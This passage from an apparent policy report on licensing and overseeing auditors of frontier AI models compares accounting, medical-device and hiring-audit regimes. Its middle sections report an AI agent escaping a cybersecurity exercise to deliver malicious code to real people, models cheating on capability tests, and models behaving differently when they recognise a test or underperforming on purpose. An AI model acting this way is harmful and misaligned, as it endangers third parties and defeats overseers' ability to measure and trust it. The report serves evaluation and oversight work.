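| Regime | Public staff | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
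|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

The results vary enormously with the industry chosen, and scaling up from 40 nuclear specialists gives a figure of well over a thousand. The researchers call their figures rough approximations and note that revenue may not track the demand for audits, because a developer whose sales double doesn't necessarily release twice as many models.

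The figure for accounting is misleading because it counts only two SEC employees, who deal with the PCAOB's appointments and budget, and leaves out the board itself, which planned for 817 staff in 2026. On the same scale, they would come to about 140, roughly as many as for medical devices. Supervising private auditors therefore takes far more staff than the table suggests, at least if the supervisor inspects their work.

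A second estimate in the same paper starts from individual tasks. If the risks are high, having experts probe a model for dangerous abilities could take 10 to 100 people for a month, while an automated benchmark would need one to three people for a week. The range for expert tests is wide enough to make budgeting hard. An institute with 200 testers could carry out 24 to 240 of them a year, and the 36 people in the Commission's evaluation unit when its enforcement powers began could manage 4 to 43, even if they did nothing else.

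### The cost of oversight

The PCAOB budgeted $362.1 million for 2026, nearly 10% less than the year before, and planned to cut its staff from 864 to 817 (PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* (2025)). Its funding comes from fees on listed companies and broker-dealers. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, justified further control over the board by warning of "potentially excessive burdens" on audit firms (CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026)). Expertise is also expensive. The board's chair had been earning $672,676 a year, partly because the board wanted to attract people from private accounting.

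This is a lot of money, but the board has other duties and supervises the auditors of a huge stock market. Even if the board spent all of it on inspections, each published report would cost less than $2.5 million, and a report on one of the largest firms covers about 64 audits. An overseer can also save money by inspecting only a sample, since Lamoreaux's results suggest that the possibility of an inspection is enough to affect auditors.

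In PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a critic inside the board argued that it could cut inspectors by inspecting fewer audits and relying more on each firm's own quality management. This would save money but lose much of what distinguishes checking from screening. The board would again be judging procedures, and the nuclear inspectors who followed approved procedures still missed cracks. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants to use firms' own assessments to find the riskiest audits, which could mean inspecting more of them (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026)). This seems a better use of the assessments, provided that inspectors also choose some audits at random, because a firm could rate its worst work as safe.

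### Whether enough certifiers would remain

Oversight can also drive certifiers away. The departure of the 600 small auditors was a benefit if DeFond and Lennox are right, but if Fargher and colleagues are right, companies lost hundreds of possible auditors, perhaps without getting better audits.

The shortage was worse for medical devices. By December 2020, more than three years after the EU published its new regulations, only 18 notified bodies had approval for general medical devices. The European Commission acknowledges that very few had been designated when the regulations took effect and that this created bottlenecks. Numbers later recovered, and Austria's public health institute, GÖG (2026), counted 53 notified bodies with approval under one or both regulations in early 2026.

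That bottleneck is mainly an argument against slow screening, because each notified body needed a new approval before it could certify anything under the new rules. An overseer that checks finished work can let certifiers keep working while it reviews them. But it needs skilled reviewers, and may have to hire them from the certifiers it supervises. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies that a public body could call on when demand rises.

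### Who influences the overseer

An overseer can come to serve the industry it supervises, which economists call regulatory capture. Recent events have raised this suspicion about the PCAOB, which oversees auditors. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The new chair, Logothetis, is a retired auditor from EY, one of the four largest audit firms (JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*).

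In August 2026 the board published its 2025 results for those four firms. Inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 8% of the firms' inspected audits, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the odds of the four firms' latest improvement happening by chance at 1 in 14,000.

The article suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed findings after firms complained. The board had issued a study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement but offered none this time. The four reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. This would fit private challenges by some firms. The article presents this as speculation. Audits may have improved, since the rate was already falling, and inspectors may have picked easier audits. The board's ethics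 rules may also have kept Logothetis out of any decision about EY.

The board is still operating. In November 2026 it approved a plan for 2026 to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). It intends to overhaul inspections and registration so that it finds bad audits sooner. In June, however, it proposed to stop requiring the largest auditors to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

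A public body that tests AI models itself would have the same problem, because politicians would still set its budget and choose its leaders. Publishing results provides some protection. Outsiders noticed the sudden fall in deficiencies only because the law makes the board publish its results, and they could judge the fall better if the board also published the findings it removed. The EU's joint teams offer another safeguard, since a notified body with friends in its own country's authority must also satisfy assessors from elsewhere.

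## Does the evidence carry over to advanced AI?

Evidence about certifiers' incentives probably carries over to advanced AI better than evidence about their accuracy. An evaluator that fears losing a client has much the same reason to keep quiet whether it tests chimneys or AI models. But researchers could measure the accuracy of pollution auditors and cancer laboratories only because three conditions held, and an advanced model meets them only in part.

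| Condition | Pollution audits and laboratory tests | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The object stays the same | A second team measured the same chimney about ten days later, or laboratories received near-identical samples | A saved copy stays the same, but the developer can change the product around it at any time |
| Experts agree on the measure | The law set a limit for each pollutant | Evaluators often have to invent the test |
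| Someone can find the true value | A back-check or reference value supplied it | Usually only if someone planted the fault or it later causes an incident |

### Chance variation between runs

Because an AI model's responses vary, an evaluator has to repeat a test and count how often a behaviour occurs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times across several models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent left the exercise in ten of those runs and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its own model, Mythos 5, did this in nine of 43 runs.

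The observed rate is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. An evaluator that ran the exercise once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

Chance also makes a back-check harder to interpret. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 8% of runs, and two equally good evaluators run the test ten times each. Each has a 57% chance of seeing at least one violation, so there is a 49% chance that only one of them reports it. With 50 runs each, the chance of disagreement falls to 3%. An overseer that ignored the number of runs could easily punish an honest and competent evaluator.

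Detecting rare behaviour takes far more runs. If a model breaks the rules 1% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which is expensive when each run is a long task. UK AISI has published software that repeats a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. It has also found that giving a model more computing power changes how capable it appears. Two evaluators could therefore run the same test correctly and get different results because one gave the model more computing power.

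### Changes after the test

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of outside audits for the companies that build the most advanced models. Its many authors include staff of organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of them would probably gain work from the proposal. One problem it describes is "configuration drift", in which the model stays the same but the developer changes its instructions, filters or access to tools. Any of these changes can make the product more dangerous, so an accurate report can become misleading within days or weeks.

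To back-check an AI evaluator fairly, an overseer would therefore need a saved copy of the model, with the same settings and tools the evaluator used. It would also need to check whether the public was using that version. A company may run many versions at once, including some that only its own staff can use, and an evaluator that examines only the best-known product may miss a riskier one.

Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse automatically when something important changes. They concede that experts do not yet agree on how large a change should trigger a lapse.

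### Tests that evaluators have to invent

After the incident, AISI built a new test to see whether other models would behave the same way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated scenarios. In each, a model received a cybersecurity challenge with a stated target, and AISI recorded whether it tried to deliver malicious code to someone unrelated to the challenge. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none.

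Mythos 5's figure was 60% in the simulations and 21% in the original exercise, and it is hard to say which is right. The two tests counted different things, and each simulated scenario began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have made models more likely to use drastic methods. Mythos 5 did worst on both tests, so its ranking seems more reliable than either percentage.

Smaller choices affected the results too. Järviniemi and colleagues also recreated the original incident in a simulation and asked the models whether an attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models often answered yes but attacked anyway when they resumed the task. When the researchers instead asked whether the target was a real person, only three models showed a clear gap between answers and actions. In the 100 scenarios, Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of 200 runs, so its 8% figure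 may be too low.

None of this means AISI did poor work. Another competent team could have made different choices and published different numbers, and an overseer with no true value to compare them against would struggle to tell which team was better. The overseer could more easily judge whether an evaluator had noticed and disclosed the weaknesses of its test, as AISI did.

High scores also need checking. AISI reported in July 2026 that it found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. A competent evaluator therefore has to examine how a model reached its answer before crediting it with the skill.

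### When a model recognises a test

PIP was able to hide its industrial silicone from TÜV Rheinland's auditors because it knew when they were coming. An AI model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, even if nobody at the developer planned this. Tests often look artificial, and a model's training may have rewarded good conduct in situations that resemble them.

This can distort the result in either direction. A model may look safer than it is if it suspects somebody is checking its conduct and behaves better than usual, or more dangerous if it thinks the people in an exercise are fictional and does things it would not do to real people.

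Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of both. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its written reasoning that its conduct might be being tested. Newer Anthropic models raised this possibility much more often and broke the rules much less often. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or only better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation, although both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. Two expert teams could therefore agree on what the models did and still disagree about how far to trust the newer ones outside a test, which is what a buyer or regulator most wants to know.

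GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead overstate what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. But a model's belief that nothing is real is a poor excuse for bad behaviour. In the original incident, Mythos 5 called real people "personas" and often gave bad reasons for thinking they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

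An evaluator therefore needs skills that a laboratory measuring lead in water does not. The evaluator has to make tests realistic, estimate how often the model suspects a test, and judge how much that suspicion weakens the conclusion. A licensing exam with planted faults could test some of these skills by including a model that deliberately underperforms. AISI ran a similar exercise in late 2025 to compare ten methods of detecting such models.

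### Access to the model

DeAngelo's P(discover) depends on both an evaluator's skill and what it can see. AISI had the models' full written reasoning for its investigation and could switch off some of their safeguards. Järviniemi and colleagues call the reasoning crucial to understanding the incident but warn that it may not reflect what drives a model's behaviour. They lacked detailed information about how developers had trained the models, so their explanation of why Mythos 5 misbehaved relies on indirect evidence.

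Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most evaluators had only the same access as the public. A mediocre team with deep access might find more than an excellent team without it, so a comparison of evaluators' records would have to account for differences in access.

### Running tests safely

A pollution auditor is unlikely to cause pollution by measuring it, but an AI evaluator can do harm during a test. AISI had deliberately connected its exercise to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to see what the models could do. It discovered the incident on 28 July 2026 through unusual data transfers, contained it within about an hour, and has since tightened its security and monitoring.

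Other evaluators have had trouble too. Anthropic traced four incidents to tests built by one evaluation partner. The instructions for Claude described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the real internet. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, disclosed two outside attacks on its systems. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers did not reach any sensitive information.

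Security is one of the easier parts of competence to check before granting a licence. An authority can hire specialists to attack an applicant's systems and watch the applicant run a harmless trial to see whether the model stays contained. AISI and METR published their own failures, which is some evidence of honesty, but nobody can count the incidents that other evaluators may not have disclosed.

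### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state in every report how much confidence it supports, on a four-level scale. They also give costs, which are their own very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit may miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of several versions from the outside, and some internal documents | Undisclosed systems, abilities that are hard to bring out, deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
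| 2, moderate | Months or longer; partial access to the model's inner workings, decision records and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; also checks of hardware and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

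They recommended level 1 as the minimum for every developer near the frontier and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered level 1 the highest anyone had achieved. They thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026, and that levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 with heavy investment.

The scale would help readers tell a quick look from a thorough audit, even when the same firm did both. But a licence approves an auditor, not the individual audits that the scale describes. A licensed evaluator with excellent staff could still produce only a level 1 report if the developer allowed it three weeks and a few documents. At level 1, the auditor also takes much of what the company says on trust.

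The independence rules become stricter with each level. Level 1 requires only ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds accreditation, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on how much an auditor can rely on one client. Level 3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

### What an authority could check in advance

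Some of these proposals suit a licence much better than others.

| Proposal | Could an authority check it when granting a licence? |
|---|---|
| Lead auditors own no shares in a company they audit | Partly, from their current holdings, but they may not have clients yet |
| No single client provides too much of the auditor's income | Yes for an established firm, from its accounts; a new firm has only forecasts |
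| Staff wait before moving between auditors and developers | Yes for recent arrivals, no for future departures |
| Payment does not depend on the findings | Only in a model contract; each real contract needs a later check |
| Deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance | Yes, from documents or, better, from a test with planted faults |
| Secure handling of models and secrets | Yes, from documents and a trial attack |
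| Enough access to the company | No, because the developer or the law decides this for each audit |
| Another auditor could reproduce the findings | No, because there is no finished work to reproduce |

The limit on income from one client would be hard to meet. Other professions often set it at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and there may not be that many developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of work.

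They make similar allowances for staff. Many people who understand advanced models own shares in the companies that build them, and private shares can be hard to sell quickly. A recent employee of a developer could therefore do a narrow technical task on an audit but not lead it. This seems a sensible compromise if the lead auditor knows enough to challenge the specialist's work.

Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB to cover everything that an authority cannot check in advance. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation, and it might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. They also suggest measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Frequent disagreement would be a warning, but auditors who agree could still be making the same error.

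### Who pays today's evaluators

METR shows how far an evaluator can go to avoid developers' money. It says it is funded by donations, and according to its donation page, it does not accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. According to an undated forum post by elizabethbarnes, METR had not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. It does accept free use of their models, which has commercial value and would not be easy to replace.

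Donations free an evaluator from relying on client fees but can make it dependent on a donor. Epoch AI, a research non-profit that builds tests for AI models, lists on its *Our funding* page a single grant of $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Publishing the list lets readers look for the donor's interests. But a donor may own part of an AI company, much as Moody's and some of the companies it rated shared investors.

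Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes this complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that the standard lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed, and that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

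### Who grants access, and where staff come from

An evaluator that takes no fee may still want a developer to invite it back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this pressure, and pooled funding would not remove it either. In Gujarat, plants had to accept their assigned auditors, but most evaluators of advanced AI depend on the developer's permission.

METR's history shows how much the terms of an evaluation matter. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered audits. METR had worked under confidentiality agreements, lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. It has since got Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part in a joint risk assessment, as its *Why donate?* describes.

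In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it grants. The last objection would apply to any evaluator, however honest. A legal right of access, like the one Illinois gives its auditors, would partly address it.

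Some evaluators do have close ties to AI developers. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR competes with developers for specialists, so its staff may receive job offers from companies they assess. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Guidelight, whose chief executive once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

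Some evaluators have ties that might lead them to exaggerate a danger rather than favour developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Publishing the methods and giving another team the same access might reveal this bias, but a ban on owning shares would not. AISI has done something similar by giving METR the transcripts of its incident for an independent review.

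### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required independent audits of some AI systems since July 2023, but it does not license the auditors. Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias by race and sex, and must publish the results.

The auditor compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. American employment law often treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

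*Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. This may be because the tools were fair, or because employers with worse results decided that the law did not apply to them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints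 and inaccurate reviews. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the comptroller also criticised the department's reviews of bias audits. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

These findings show that an independent auditor achieves little if the client can decide that it needs no audit and the regulator rarely checks. Neither the study nor the comptroller's review appears to have recalculated the ratios from the original data, so it is unclear whether the auditors were honest or competent, and whether a licence would have improved the audits.

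The evidence from hiring audits is even less informative about evaluators of frontier models. A hiring audit applies a fixed formula to records of past decisions, and anyone with the same records can repeat the calculation. An evaluator of a frontier model may have to invent a test, worry that the model will recognise it, and bring out a dangerous ability that the model has never shown. Frontier developers also have less room than employers to exempt themselves, at least in Illinois, where computing power and revenue determine who needs an audit. The city's trouble with enforcement is the most likely to recur, since a regulator that struggles to notice a missing hiring audit would need far more expertise to recognise a bad audit of an advanced model.
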